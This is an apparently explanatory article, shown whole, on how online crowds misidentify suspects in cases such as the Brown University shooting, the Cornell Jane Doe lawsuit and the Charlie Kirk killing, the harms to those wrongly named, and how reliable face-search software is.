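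The model explains why people agree on a name, but not why they become certain of it. When the first two people agree, the chance that they are right is only about 63%, and it stays there however many others join in, because the others are copying. An onlooker who understood this would stay doubtful, but one who mistook ten posts for ten independent judgements would be about 98% sure. Many people probably become confident in a wrong name this way, by copying others and forgetting that the others were copying too.

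A real manhunt differs from the model in several ways, and most of them make matters worse.

- There are thousands of possible culprits, and the right one may not be under discussion. Nobody on X was proposing Neves Valente, so no amount of agreement about the names on offer could have been correct.
- People's clues aren't independent. Everyone who compared Kharbouch's photograph with the police image was looking at much the same pictures, and a misleading camera angle would mislead all of them.
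- Doubters are harder to see. If 1,000 people look at two photographs and 30 see a likeness, those 30 may post while most of the other 970 scroll on. A reader then sees 30 people agreeing.
- People can wait, which helps. In the model everyone has to name someone when their turn comes, whereas online anyone can say nothing until the police know more.

The model also implies that one reliable public announcement should break a wrong cascade, because the cascade rests on very little evidence. That is roughly what happened to the rumour about Tripathi once NBC and the Associated Press reported that he was not a suspect. But the accusations against Kharbouch persisted after Neronha spoke, because many of the accusers thought the authorities were hiding something and took a denial as further evidence of it. The model doesn't account for people who reason this way.

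Some of what people said about Kharbouch looks like a cascade. Johnson told his audience of "major reports" about a known individual. The blog National File wrote that "unconfirmed reports" identified Kharbouch as the prime suspect. The pundit Jack Posobiec called the man "one of the guys who people are looking at". Each offered other people's suspicion as a reason for suspicion. But other users had their own reasons, however bad, such as the deleted pages or the walk. Without a minute-by-minute count like the one for Tripathi, it is hard to say how much of the agreement came from copying.

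Posobiec also said that a source had told him police were looking into the student. This may have been true, since Kharbouch's lawyers did answer police inquiries. But when thousands of people accuse someone, police have to check him, if only to rule him out. So the rumour might have caused their interest, in which case that interest added no evidence against him.

### Who gets searched

The police footage did not show the gunman's religion, nationality or politics, but many users supplied these themselves. Posobiec said on the programme War Room that the man "might be some kind of Muslim, might be some kind of migrant" and that he had "matched the profile that people were looking at". The public description covered only the gunman's build, height and clothes, so that profile came from the crowd.

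Kharbouch's lawyers say that people accused him merely because he is Palestinian. In a letter reproduced in Brown University's *Following identification of shooting suspect, Brown begins ‘path of repair’* (2025), the university's president, Christina Paxson, wrote more cautiously that "some" of the speculation about members of the university rested on ethnic origin, culture and religion. Her claim is easier to defend, since the first posts did claim a resemblance. But many people at Brown must have resembled a stocky masked figure of average height, so resemblance alone does not explain why someone chose Kharbouch's photographs for the comparison.

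Prejudice worsens the problem of coincidental matches while seeming to solve it. Suppose a crowd guesses at the gunman's motive and so searches only 300 campus activists instead of 20,000 people. If 1 in 50 fits the gunman's description, the crowd is down to six names, which feels like progress. But if the guess about motive is wrong, all six are innocent. The crowd would have found about six matches in any other group of 300.

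It also affects what people find suspicious once they have a name. The activist Laura Loomer said she had found a YouTube channel under Kharbouch's name with Islamic videos and others about building electronic devices at home. She gave no sign of having confirmed that the channel was his, and home electronics is a common hobby. Axios reported that popular right-wing figures treated his being Palestinian, openly queer and outspoken on Gaza as suspicious in itself.

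A possible motive does little to single out one person when thousands share it, even if motive is legitimate evidence that detectives also consider. Here, people were guessing at the motive as well. A political attack was not an absurd idea, since one of the students who died was vice president of Brown's College Republicans. The venture capitalist Shaun Maguire wrote that the gunman was very likely a pro-Palestinian activist of Palestinian heritage, and also suggested, falsely, that Loureiro was Jewish and pro-Israel. That mistake made the two attacks seem to fit one political story. The gunman's actual connection to the victims in the two cases was that he had once studied at Brown and had once studied with Loureiro.

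After police named Neves Valente, Loomer kept claiming that the shooter was a Muslim who had shouted "Allahu Akbar". This is the best evidence that politics mattered. Resemblance can't have sustained her theory by then, because there was no longer an unidentified figure to compare anyone with.

### Rewards for the first name

After releasing the first man on Sunday evening, officials named nobody until late on Thursday. For most of that time they had no name. By Wednesday car rental records had led them to Neves Valente, but they planned to detain him when he returned the car, and publishing his name might have warned him. During those four days everybody wanted a name, and anyone who posted one online was offering an answer.

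People in an emergency have good reasons to pass on unconfirmed reports. Students at Brown were posting about the shooting on Sidechat, an anonymous campus message board, 15 minutes before the university sent its first alert, according to the Associated Press' *As a shooting unfolded at Brown, students turned to anonymous app* (2026), which analysed nearly 8,000 posts from the following 36 hours. One student wrote that they would rather hear misinformation than have people keep quiet. That is reasonable for warnings, because people lose only a few minutes if they avoid a street unnecessarily. But a false accusation harms someone who had no say in whether to run the risk.

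The person who posts the accusation risks much less. Views come in immediately, while the truth may take days, so a wrong name can get as much attention as a right one. Waiting to check mostly gives someone else time to post first. Users can also protect themselves with disclaimers. Loomer said she was "not saying that he is the shooter" while alleging a massive cover-up on his behalf, and Johnson added "innocent until proven guilty". After police had identified Neves Valente, @0hour1 wrote to Kharbouch: "I never said it was you. I said you fit the description".

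Axios argues that platforms reward speed and outrage, and that corrections seldom spread as far as the original claims. The article offers examples rather than measurements, but the five false tweets about Tripathi for every correction are consistent with its argument. Money may also be a motive, as it apparently was for whoever ran the fake Fox account that accused Michael Mallinson. It is unclear whether anyone accused Kharbouch for money, and several of the people involved plainly had political reasons.

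A lack of official information can't be the whole explanation. Users of Reddit's Providence forum had no more of it than users of X, but O'Brien (2025), in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, found that harmful accusations were largely absent from the forum. Volunteers moderate it, and the chief moderator remembered the damage that Reddit users had done to the Tripathi family. The comparison is imperfect because a local forum attracts people who live near each other and care less about a national audience. But that difference also suggests that what people stand to gain from an accusation affects how readily they make one.

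False names can also waste investigators' time. Kharbouch's lawyers said the campaign had probably distracted police, and the head of the state police, Darnell Weaver, said misinformation had complicated the search. A review by the Police Executive Research Forum, a consulting firm the city hired, found that tips had inundated officials, who at first had no system that could handle the volume, according to Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026). The reviewers also found that, partly because of federal involvement, investigators had given a lot of attention to a credible lead that came to nothing. None of these accounts includes how many hours investigators spent on Kharbouch.

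### What AI did and did not contribute

AI appeared in the Brown search mostly as altered pictures. On Wednesday 17 December the Providence police chief, Oscar Perez, urged the public not to rely on AI-generated images circulating on social media. His department had released video it called "enhanced" the day before. CBS News' *Brown University shooting investigators release new "enhanced" footage of person of interest* (2025) describes zoomed-in clips, which people can make without AI.

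AI was of little help to police at first because the gunman's mask prevented face recognition from working. AI-powered number-plate cameras helped them trace his car, but only after they had learned from the Reddit post what kind of car to look for.

There is no good evidence that AI produced Kharbouch's name. McCarthy traces the claims to the anonymous account that posted pictures of Kharbouch beside police footage. Cercone, Axios and Media Matters describe people comparing bodies and walks and reading meaning into deleted web pages, and none of them mentions a face search, a chatbot or an AI-enhanced image as the source of the name. Somebody could have used such a tool privately before the first post, but people could have done everything in the public record with 2013 technology. X does use machine learning to choose which posts people see, and this may well have widened the accusation's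 audience, though none of these reports measured the effect.

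## When do crowds find the right person?

While X users were accusing Mustapha Kharbouch, a man on Reddit's Providence forum was telling police which car to look for. The police affidavit calls him only John. Peter Neronha, Rhode Island's attorney general, said John's information "blew this case right open".

### What John saw

John had run into the gunman, Claudio Neves Valente, several times before the shooting. According to GBH's *How a Reddit tipster cracked the Brown University shooting case* (2025), an Associated Press report on the affidavit, they met in a bathroom of the engineering building hours before the attack, and John noticed that the man's clothes were wrong for the weather. John also saw him a few blocks away near a grey Nissan, and the man suddenly turned round when he saw John. The man kept running off each time they met, in what John called a "game of cat and mouse". John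 shouted to ask why he was circling the block when his car was behind him, and the man asked why John was harassing him. Eventually John saw him approach the Nissan again and decided to walk away.

When police released pictures of the person they were looking for, John recognised him. He wrote on Reddit that police needed to look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental", according to Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*. O'Brien dates the post to Monday 15 December, while WBUR (2025) puts it at 8:30 on Tuesday morning. Other users urged John to contact the FBI, and he said he had. Someone also sent the post anonymously to a tip line, and it reached police on Tuesday. On Wednesday John walked up to officers in the street and told them he had written the post.

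Until then police had not connected any vehicle to the gunman. With John's description they found video of a Nissan Sentra with Florida plates, then searched a network of more than 70 street cameras that record passing cars. The cameras had recorded the Nissan at least 14 times, starting nearly two weeks before the attack. Police got a name from the rental company's records.

John had an advantage over the people who accused Kharbouch. He had noticed one man, in the right building on the right day, before the crime, so he wasn't picking the best likeness out of thousands of profiles. He could still have been wrong, since people have many reasons to avoid a stranger who shouts at them. But he reported a car rather than a name, and police could look for the car in footage he had never seen. If he had been mistaken, detectives would have wasted some hours and perhaps questioned an innocent driver.

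Posting in public was risky because the gunman could have read the post and abandoned the car. The post seems to have done no harm, since he had probably been dead for days when police found him.

The forum played a modest part. Its users urged a witness to go to the police, and the forwarded copy may have mattered when the police were receiving so many tips. That is good evidence for asking the public what they saw, but weaker evidence for letting them work out who did it. On the day John met the police, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island told online speculators "who have no idea what they're talking about" to "just shut up". That criticism didn't apply to John, who was a witness.

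### The Sedition Hunters

The best evidence that a crowd can do detective work comes from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. More than 2,000 people took part, and many filmed it. Volunteers calling themselves Sedition Hunters soon gathered around a Twitter hashtag to identify the participants. By August, prosecutors had filed more than 575 federal criminal complaints, and the FBI had repeatedly relied on tips from amateur investigators, according to Michigan Public (2021).

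Court documents confirm some of this. *Sedition Hunters* (Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2021) cites an arrest warrant which states that a tip from the group provided a possible identity for a man in an FBI photograph. Another warrant uses the volunteers' nickname for a suspect 13 times. A judge also postponed one rioter's sentencing after volunteers found video that appeared to show him assaulting a police officer, an offense prosecutors had not charged him with.

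For a larger study also short-titled *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) collected 321,662 tweets that 65,282 users posted with the hashtag over a year. Only about 8% contained anything new, and the rest were reposts. When the researchers used software to group the new tweets by topic, nearly half fitted no topic. Tweets in the most prominent group asked people to share a suspect's picture and contact the FBI. In the network of reposts, 63% of accounts were linked to just one other account, and fewer than 2% were linked to more than ten. The main account never reposted anyone else.

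A small number of volunteers made the material and tens of thousands of people passed it on, whereas on r/findbostonbombers anyone could circle a face in a photo. The volunteers collected several pictures of each suspect into a poster and gave the person a nickname such as #lordlonghair, which let people pool evidence without using a real name. The posters told readers to send names to the FBI and not to post them on social media.

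The group adopted this rule only after a string of misidentifications. In one, people accused David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter, of throwing a fire extinguisher at police. He looked like the man in the footage, who wore a hat with the letters "CFD". Firehouse's *Ex-Chicago Firefighter Put Through Hell over Mistaken Identity* reports that Quintavalle was in Chicago that day, shopping for groceries and celebrating his wife's birthday. The man in the hat had belonged to the fire department in Chester, Pennsylvania. The letters were a useful clue, but they fit more than one department, and people stopped looking after the bigger one. NBC Chicago's *‘Needs to Stop:' Internet Users Misidentify Retired Chicago Firefighter as Riot Suspect* reports that Quintavalle received harassing phone calls. Months later, Venkatagiri and colleagues found that a tweet naming him was still online,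 from an account with more than 26,000 followers.

In another error, volunteers concluded that a suspect had taped over the logo on his hat. The "tape" was an artefact of AI enhancement.

The rule against naming people was also only a request. Yu and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring or enforcing it and warned that terrible mistakes could easily happen again. They thought that dependence on a few influential accounts made the community vulnerable to disinformation.

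Some volunteers built their own face-search tools. One site took a portrait and returned similar faces, but its creator chose not to link faces to names because he thought doing so might cause serious misidentifications. A search like this can help someone find a suspect elsewhere in the footage without suggesting who the suspect is. If the software confuses two people, volunteers may add the wrong picture to a poster. That is still dangerous because one man could be blamed for an assault another committed, but it doesn't direct strangers to anyone's home.

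The Capitol volunteers also had an easier problem than the people hunting the Boston bombers. In Boston the crowd had to guess which of thousands of spectators had done something wrong, whereas the Capitol footage often showed the offence. Police had blocked one tunnel, for instance, so a picture of someone going into it was some evidence that he had fought them. The volunteers still had to work out who the people in the footage were, but they could spend months on it.

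How often the group identified the right person is unknown. Virginia Tech's *Researchers study the crowdsourced investigation of Jan. 6, 2021* (2023) reports the research team's view that the group "generally adhered to ethical investigative guidelines", which is a judgement about conduct rather than accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured what people tweeted and did not measure whether the names they sent to the FBI were correct.

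Training might make volunteers more productive. *OSINT Research Studios* (2024) describes sessions in which trained novices helped professional investigators search publicly available material. One investigator received 29 submissions in a session, compared with 15 leads from an open call to the public. But these numbers don't show how many were correct, and another investigator complained that some notes contained only "signs" or "a building".

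### Experiments with soldiers' portraits

To measure accuracy, researchers need cases where somebody knows the answer. Luther's group at Virginia Tech, which also studied the Sedition Hunters, has used portraits of American Civil War soldiers. *Photo Sleuth* (Mohanty, Thames and colleagues, 2019) describes a public website where users upload an unidentified portrait and tag details such as the coat colour or the rank on the shoulder straps. The site uses the tags to narrow a gallery of identified soldiers, and face-recognition software then sorts the remaining portraits by similarity. The user makes the final decision without seeing the similarity scores.

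In the first month, users matched 119 photographs to 88 soldiers. One of the paper's authors, an expert on such portraits, judged 75 of the identities right and 13 wrong. The errors were very unevenly distributed.

| Evidence besides the face | Soldiers matched | Judged right | Judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A name written on the photograph, and an identified copy of the same picture | 17 | 17 | 0 |
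| An identified copy only | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| A written name only | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Neither | 37 | 25 | 12 |

The last row is closest to a manhunt, and about a third of its names were wrong. The true figure may be higher, because the expert's "possibly yes" answers counted as right. The row also covers only the photographs in which users felt sure enough to name somebody, and they left 602 others unidentified.

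One success shows how users can check a match. The collector David Morin uploaded a portrait by a New Hampshire photographer, and the top result was William H. Baldwin, an officer in a New York regiment. Morin was sceptical because the states didn't match, but he looked further and found that Baldwin had grown up in New Hampshire. Months later, one of the researchers noticed another copy of the portrait for sale, with Baldwin's name written on the back. Limiting the search to New Hampshire regiments, which would have seemed sensible, would have excluded Baldwin.

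*Second Opinion* (Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a crowd could filter out the software's mistakes. The researchers took five portraits of soldiers whose identities they knew. For each portrait they assembled five candidates: a different picture of the same soldier and the four most similar faces of other soldiers in his army. They recruited ten experts, two per portrait, and 300 paid online workers. Each worker compared one candidate with the original portrait, feature by feature, and then rated whether the two were the same man. Six workers rated each candidate in each session.

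Of the 60 workers shown the right man, 52 accepted him, but 138 of the 240 shown a wrong candidate also accepted him. So an ordinary person's confirmation is weak evidence when the candidate closely resembles the person sought.

Averaging the six ratings barely helped, rejecting only 11 of the 40 wrong candidates, probably because the workers all saw the same misleading likeness. The researchers then counted each negative rating four times as heavily as a positive one, which rejected 30 of the 40 and never rejected the right man. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that crowds can remove 75% of false matches. But they chose that weighting after collecting the ratings, so it needs testing on new faces. Even with this weighting, at least one wrong candidate remained in six of the ten sessions. In a real search, the right man might not be on the list, in which case anyone who remained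 would be the wrong person.

Seeing the crowd's ratings also reassured the experts without correcting their mistakes. Before seeing the ratings, the experts had found every correct match, but about one in six of the candidates they accepted was wrong. Afterwards none of them changed a decision, though their average rating of how easy the task was rose from 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5, and several said they felt more confident. The experts saw individual votes and simple averages, not the weighted scores that worked better. Workers were also right more often about candidates of their own race (58%) than about others (41%), so a crowd's racial make-up can affect whom it wrongly accepts.

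*SleuthTalk* (Yuan, Mohanty and Luther, 2026) describes a more recent system that makes it easier to reject every candidate. Six participants used private workspaces, where each could invite up to nine people to discuss a shortlist. Members had to compare every candidate before voting, and they could vote for "none". The participants created nine projects and finalised no identifications. In three projects, all or most of the voters chose "none". In another, four of six members voted for the same candidate, but six earlier votes on him had been "not sure", and the project's creator declined to name him. Members explained that they had voted to pick the likeliest face, not to confirm an identity, although on a public forum the same poll would have looked like an identification.

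Each participant also posted a different portrait to a much larger Facebook group, with over 13,000 members, and half of the participants received possible names, some very quickly. The study did not check whether any of those names were right, so its results don't show which method was more accurate. Several participants wanted to use both methods, gathering suggestions from the large group and then testing them in the small one.

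### From soldiers to suspects

Most of the differences between these experiments and a live manhunt suggest that a manhunt would go worse. The soldiers sat still and usually faced the camera, whereas the Brown gunman wore a mask. Armies also kept records of who served, where and at what rank, so researchers can test a match without relying on the face. There is no similar record of everyone who might have walked past a university on a Saturday afternoon. The experiments also had no hoaxers and no audience of millions.

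Portrait collectors have their own reasons to hope for a match, since a name can raise a photograph's value. One SleuthTalk participant admitted to getting "blinders on because you want it to be that person so bad". But collectors can wait years for a second copy of a photograph to turn up, and a wrongly named soldier won't receive threats in the meantime.

The portrait experiments may understate what the public can do, because everyone in them was comparing strangers. Someone who knows the person in a police picture probably does better, as the Tsarnaevs' aunt did when she phoned the FBI. But people who know someone can still be wrong, as Sunil Tripathi's former classmate was when she thought she saw a likeness.

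The error rates from the portraits don't apply directly to manhunts. The more useful findings are that people accept lookalikes too readily and that a second piece of evidence, such as a name on the back of a portrait, removes most of the mistakes.

### Who could check the name

John and the Sedition Hunters succeeded in different ways. John had seen the gunman himself and posted within days, while the volunteers worked for months, mostly from other people's footage. In both cases, investigators could test the claim against their own evidence before anyone publicly named a suspect. The people who accused Tripathi and Kharbouch named them publicly first, and the police then had to respond.

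When a wrong name is reported privately, a detective can discard it after one phone call, while a wrong name on social media may stay there for years. Private reporting doesn't make a name any more accurate, and it still has drawbacks. Providence officials could not keep up with the volume of tips, and an innocent person may have to account for their movements.

Extra time helps only if people use it to test the claim. In the days before police named the Brown gunman, Kharbouch's accusers found more things that looked suspicious. The SleuthTalk participants had a week for each project and mostly used it to find reasons to reject a possible match.

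How often public participation works is hard to measure because successes and failures are both reported selectively. John became famous because he was right, and an equally sincere description of the wrong car would not have appeared in an affidavit. Court papers mention the Sedition Hunters' tips that helped to build a case, while reporters write about wrong names when they hurt somebody. A fair comparison would require police to publish how many tips named a person and how many of those named the right one.

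## What happens to people who are wrongly named?

In her September 2026 lawsuit, Jane Doe alleges that seven men drugged and sexually assaulted her at Cornell University's Chi Phi fraternity house in October 2024. All seven deny it. Prosecutors at first declined to bring charges. They reopened the investigation amid public outrage over the lawsuit, and New York's governor appointed a special prosecutor on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *‘I don’t go to Cornell’*, a reprint of a Korea Herald report.

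The lawsuit named seven men but gave the public little to distinguish them from others with the same names. Few details were public about one defendant, a Korean man. People looking for him found the graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, an Indonesian man, and a New York finance worker who had gone to Cornell. The Cornell degree probably made the finance worker look like a good match, but according to his LinkedIn profile, he graduated in 2020, four years before the alleged assault.

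Amateur detectives can hope to help when police are looking for an unidentified gunman. In this case, the court and prosecutors already had the defendants' names, so strangers were mostly trying to expose or punish the men. Sarita Schoenebeck, who studies online harassment at the University of Michigan, told Wallack and colleagues that people turn to doxxing when they believe the justice system has failed. The original decision not to charge anyone gave them a reason to believe that. Even the Pennsylvania student said he understood the impulse.

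### A wrong address in the court file

On 16 September the complainant's lawyers filed a routine form asking the court to assign a judge. It included the home address of a family in upstate New York whose son, a 23-year-old Marine Corps sergeant, shares a name with one of the defendants. The sergeant has never been to Cornell and was stationed in North Carolina on the date in question, according to his lawyer's letter, quoted in RadarOnline's *U.S. Marine's Family Receives 'Death Threats'* (2026).

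Ten days later, a man came to the family's door in the evening and asked the sergeant's mother whether the sergeant was her son. She thought she was about to hear that her son was dead, but the man handed her a 101-page lawsuit. She described the visit to The Free Press in an interview that Townhall's *How the Cornell Rape Story Led to This Family Becoming Collateral Damage* (2026) reproduces at length.

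People started searching for the defendant's name as soon as the complainant sued, so some might have found the sergeant anyway. But the court file made the mistake much more convincing, because even a careful person who looked past social media to the official record would have found what seemed to be confirmation. The sergeant's sister received a text that combined a photograph of the Cornell defendant with a satellite image of her brother's house.

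The complainant's lawyers filed a corrected form, but the original stayed available in the state's electronic court system. On 9 October, 23 days after the first filing, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond sealed several documents and condemned the harassment as "brash, reckless, and ultimately dangerous internet vigilantism". She also asked the lawyers and the public to calm down before somebody got hurt, according to *Un vétéran harcelé par erreur* (2026), a French news report. The complainant's lawyer, Thomas Giuffra, apologised to the family.

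Sealing the file stopped new readers from finding the address there, but it couldn't remove the copies people had already posted. CBS News' *Judge allows Jane Doe to remain anonymous* reports that on 23 October Perry-Bond ruled that the complainant could remain anonymous and suggested extending the same protection to the defendants. Anonymity for the defendants from the start might have prevented most of the namesake errors, but by late October their names had been circulating for weeks.

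### Former members and other women

Users also targeted people merely for having belonged to the fraternity. One Facebook post showed pictures of Chi Phi members and claimed that 50 others "knew what was happening and did NOTHING". Some posts included men who had graduated before October 2024. The names and photographs were correct, but the posts implicated the men in something that allegedly happened after they had left.

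Other people were trying to name the complainant. Giuffra said users had wrongly identified at least three women as Jane Doe. A columnist for The Journal, an Irish news site, saw photographs of a couple who users claimed were the complainant and her boyfriend. The couple had no verified link to the case. One user admitted that the identification was unconfirmed but had "batch downloaded" the woman's posts in case it turned out to be true. Deleting her accounts after that would not have erased the user's copies of her pictures.

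After a rape lawsuit against Cornell, many women and some men posted "I am Jane Doe", partly to make the complainant harder to find. One of them, a photographer in the Midwest, wanted "to confuse the AI models" and later saw that AI had identified her as the complainant, according to the Associated Press' *'Jane Doe' solidarity posts flood social media after Cornell rape lawsuit*. She got the claim removed.

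There is no comparable evidence that AI led anyone to the men's namesakes. Wallack and colleagues do not mention a face search or a chatbot in connection with them, and neither does *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026), an AFP report reprinted in The Straits Times. Someone may have asked a chatbot privately, but they already had a name they could search for on LinkedIn.

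### Two errors after Charlie Kirk's death

Nobody has explained why the person who started the rumour picked Michael Mallinson. He supposedly looked like the man police detained, but that doesn't explain how anyone came across him. His photograph was easy to find because an X account in his name had posted it in 2020, according to a fact-check that Abels and colleagues cite.

The misidentification of a paralegal in Washington state is easier to follow because KUOW's *Conservatives falsely accused her of assassinating Charlie Kirk* gives her account.

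1. On 9 September 2025, the day before the shooting, she posted jokes on X in which she pretended to represent the soft drink Dr Pepper.
2. A user called "Omar", whom she didn't know, reposted one of them. Omar also wrote that Kirk was coming to their college, that they hoped someone "evaporates him", and that "something big" would happen the next day.
3. When an account's latest post is a repost, she explained, Google Images can show the profile picture of the person who wrote the original. People who searched for Omar's username therefore saw her face above it.
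4. Someone took a screenshot of that result, and it spread. Omar then deleted the account, so people could no longer simply look at the profile and see that the picture was wrong.

The paralegal's face could have appeared with Omar's name without anyone lying, but some users then edited her photograph into screenshots of Omar's account. Malashenko (2025), in *Photo Described As X User "@NajraGalvz" Does NOT Belong To That Account*, found another post that called Omar an "alleged 17 year old trans shooter". The paralegal is transgender but was 29. When the FBI released pictures of a thin white man the next day, some people said he looked like her.

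A Seattle trans woman misidentified as Charlie Kirk's killer thinks her picture spread because many on the right wanted the killer to be a trans woman. That is hard to prove from the posts alone, but one user who shared her photograph promised to "take down this deranged community" if the shooter was trans. The post received 77,000 likes, according to Gaitán in *Seattle trans woman faces hate after being misidentified as Charlie Kirk’s killer*.

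### Threats, homes and jobs

The most common harm in these accounts is a large volume of threats. The paralegal estimated that she received hundreds of messages from people who wanted to find and kill her. McCarthy (2025), in *People misidentified as Charlie Kirk's shooter fear retaliation*, reviewed some of them, including one that said "we're coming for you". Strangers told the sergeant's family "I will find you" and "Rope is cheap and gravity is free." Probably very few people who write such things intend to act on them, but the recipient can't tell which ones do.

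A published address makes the threats much more frightening. People threw garbage into the yard of the sergeant's family, and police had to guard the house. Giuffra said someone also made a false report that sent armed police to the complainant's home. The same report with a namesake's address would send them to the home of people with no connection to the case. The paralegal thought she had escaped this kind of exposure because she hadn't yet changed her legal name, which made her harder to trace.

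Relatives often receive abuse too, sometimes before the person knows they have been accused. Mallinson's daughter had received a "very nasty message" before she phoned to warn him. The sergeant had military security at his base, according to Hindustan Times' *Cornell 7*, while his mother and sister answered the threatening calls. Someone posted the finance worker's phone number with his parents' address. Sunil Tripathi's family faced similar abuse in 2013.

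The former fraternity members may also have suffered at work. Their lawyer, Adam Ford, wrote to Cornell that employers or universities had taken action against "most of them", including putting them on leave. Ford was relaying what his clients told him, and the published excerpts don't identify the employers. An employer might mean leave as a precaution, but colleagues could easily take it as a sign of guilt. Ford asked Cornell for letters confirming that the men were not involved, which would have been much like an official clearing. Cornell declined to comment to Wallack and colleagues.

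Fear and distress can be serious even if no stranger ever turns up. The paralegal locked herself in her apartment for days. The Pennsylvania student said the experience had harmed his mental health, and that another person facing similar harassment had told him they needed therapy. The sergeant's mother said her family was struggling to sleep. Mallinson said in CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk* that his wife was "quite distressed".

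### Why denials fail

An accused person's denial is weak evidence of innocence because a guilty person would usually deny it too. If every innocent person and 95% of guilty people would deny an accusation, a denial should lower a 50% estimate of guilt only to about 49%. Ignoring a denial is therefore somewhat reasonable, and the greater mistake is being so sure of the person's guilt before hearing it.

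An alibi is much better evidence. The paralegal gave AFP screenshots of her bank transactions and her phone's location history, and her roommate confirmed where she had been. But most of the people threatening her probably never saw AFP's report. She also posted an explanation on Instagram, but said the point about search results went "over their heads". To reject the accusation on the evidence, people had to follow a multi-step explanation of how Google indexes pictures, whereas the false screenshot took a second to understand.

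Wrongly accused people also tend to lose ways of reaching others just when they need to defend themselves. X had suspended the paralegal's account for an unrelated reason, so she couldn't reply where the rumour was spreading fastest. Mallinson took his daughter's sensible advice and deleted his accounts, which protected him from abuse but made it harder to clear his name. He had to write to friends one by one, and he lost touch with people he knew through his volunteer work for a Canadian arthritis charity.

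People can ignore a correction or turn it into a joke. The paralegal asked popular accounts on TikTok and Instagram to remove her picture, and they ignored or blocked her. X told her that the posts she reported did not break its rules. When the sergeant's family said he was the wrong man, people called them liars. One user posted the sergeant's address with a caption saying it was "definitely NOT" the defendant's, supposedly so that people would know not to contact him.

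Even a very persuasive denial can leave enough believers to make someone's life miserable. If a million people believe an accusation and a denial convinces 99% of them, 10,000 still believe the accusation. If one in 500 of those sends a threat, the person receives 20 threats.

The abuse of the paralegal slowed after Tyler Robinson's arrest, presumably because people had someone else to blame. The arrest helped her more than her own explanations had. People who share the right man's name can't expect the same relief, because strangers find them through that name. An indictment or a trial in the Cornell case could bring another wave of messages.

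### How long it lasts

Many of the most popular posts showing the paralegal's face were still visible after the arrest, when Gaitán interviewed her. Lead Stories' *Photo Does NOT Show Tyler Robinson, Charlie Kirk Shooting Suspect* (2025) describes a picture of another innocent man that was also still circulating after the arrest, now with Robinson's name on it. Anyone who later searches for Robinson could come across that man's face.

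Schoenebeck said that the damage can persist long after people point out a mistake. This is plausible, but the interviews with Mallinson, the paralegal and the Cornell namesakes can't show how long the harm lasts, because they took place within days or weeks of the accusations. Mallinson worried about "longer-term ramifications" the day after the shooting, too early to know what they would be. The people who speak to reporters may also not be typical of those wrongly named. Some of the worst affected probably want no more publicity, and reporters have less reason to look for people who received only a few rude messages.

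How many people this happens to is also unclear. Wallack and colleagues write that there are few reliable statistics on how often doxxing happens. Better figures on doxxing wouldn't give the number of people wrongly named, because doxxing and wrong identification don't always occur together. The paralegal was wrongly accused, but nobody published her address. People have also doxxed some of the men whom the Cornell lawsuit does name.

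### Police and court time

Mike Rothschild, who studies conspiracy theories, told AFP that misidentifications can hinder an investigation by generating false leads. That fits what officials said about the Brown University search, but Rothschild did not estimate how much they hinder investigations.

The time officials spend dealing with the harassment is easier to see. Police guarded the sergeant's family, and a judge had to seal documents because they contained an address that should never have been included. Mallinson alerted the police. During the hunt for Kirk's killer, the paralegal called the FBI's Seattle office, where staff transferred her to the national tip line. Someone called back the next day to confirm they had received her message. These were reasonable requests for help, but they took up time that police, the FBI and the court could have spent on the crimes.

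In the Cornell case, it is hard to see what investigators could have gained in return. One Reddit post claimed that the Korean defendant was serving in the South Korean army, while an X user said she had received tips that he was on Cornell's campus. Prosecutors looking for him could start by asking the lawyers in the civil case.

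## How reliable is a face search for an unknown suspect?

People looking for the Cornell defendants started with names. After an attack by an unidentified gunman, the public usually has a picture but no name, and a face search is meant to supply the name. With good photographs, the best software now almost always finds the right person among 12 million others if he is in the gallery of photos being searched. Someone searching for an unknown suspect doesn't know whether he is.

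### From a photograph to a list of faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software that developers submit. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about those tests, Grother (2026) explains how a search works.

1. The software finds the face in the photograph and lines it up in a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the lighting or the hairstyle has changed.
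3. The software compares this list with the stored list for each face in the gallery and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. It then returns either every face whose score reaches a threshold or a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores.

The choice in the last step between a score threshold and a fixed number of faces greatly affects what the search returns. Grother gives a toy example in which the eight most similar faces have scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the search returns one face. If the operator has asked for eight faces, it returns all eight, including the one that scored 0.016.

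An airline that boards passengers by face needs a threshold because nobody checks each result. Raising the threshold makes the software miss more of the people it should find, and lowering it produces more matches to strangers. A detective may prefer a list, since the right person can rank fifth when the photograph is poor, and the detective can investigate everyone on the list.

### When the right person isn't in the gallery

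A search that always returns eight faces will return eight wrong people if the suspect isn't in the gallery. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%.

The eight wrong people will also look like the suspect, because the software picked them for that reason. A larger gallery is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains closer lookalikes. The nearest stranger among 1,000 people may look only vaguely like the suspect, while the nearest among 10 million may be very hard to tell apart from him. People are bad at rejecting such faces, as the experiment with Civil War portraits showed.

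With a strict threshold, a search can return nothing, which is often the correct answer, but an impatient user may not accept it. Grother gives an example using Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. A search with a threshold of 45 finds nobody. The operator can then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, despite having no new evidence. In Grother's example, a person then compares each lead with the photograph and looks into the circumstances. Someone posting on X may skip these checks.

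### How many false matches to expect

Suppose that a gallery contains N people, none of whom is the person sought, and that the software has a false match rate of f. Each of the N people then has a probability f of matching by mistake, so a search should return about N × f wrong people on average. The chance that nobody matches is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

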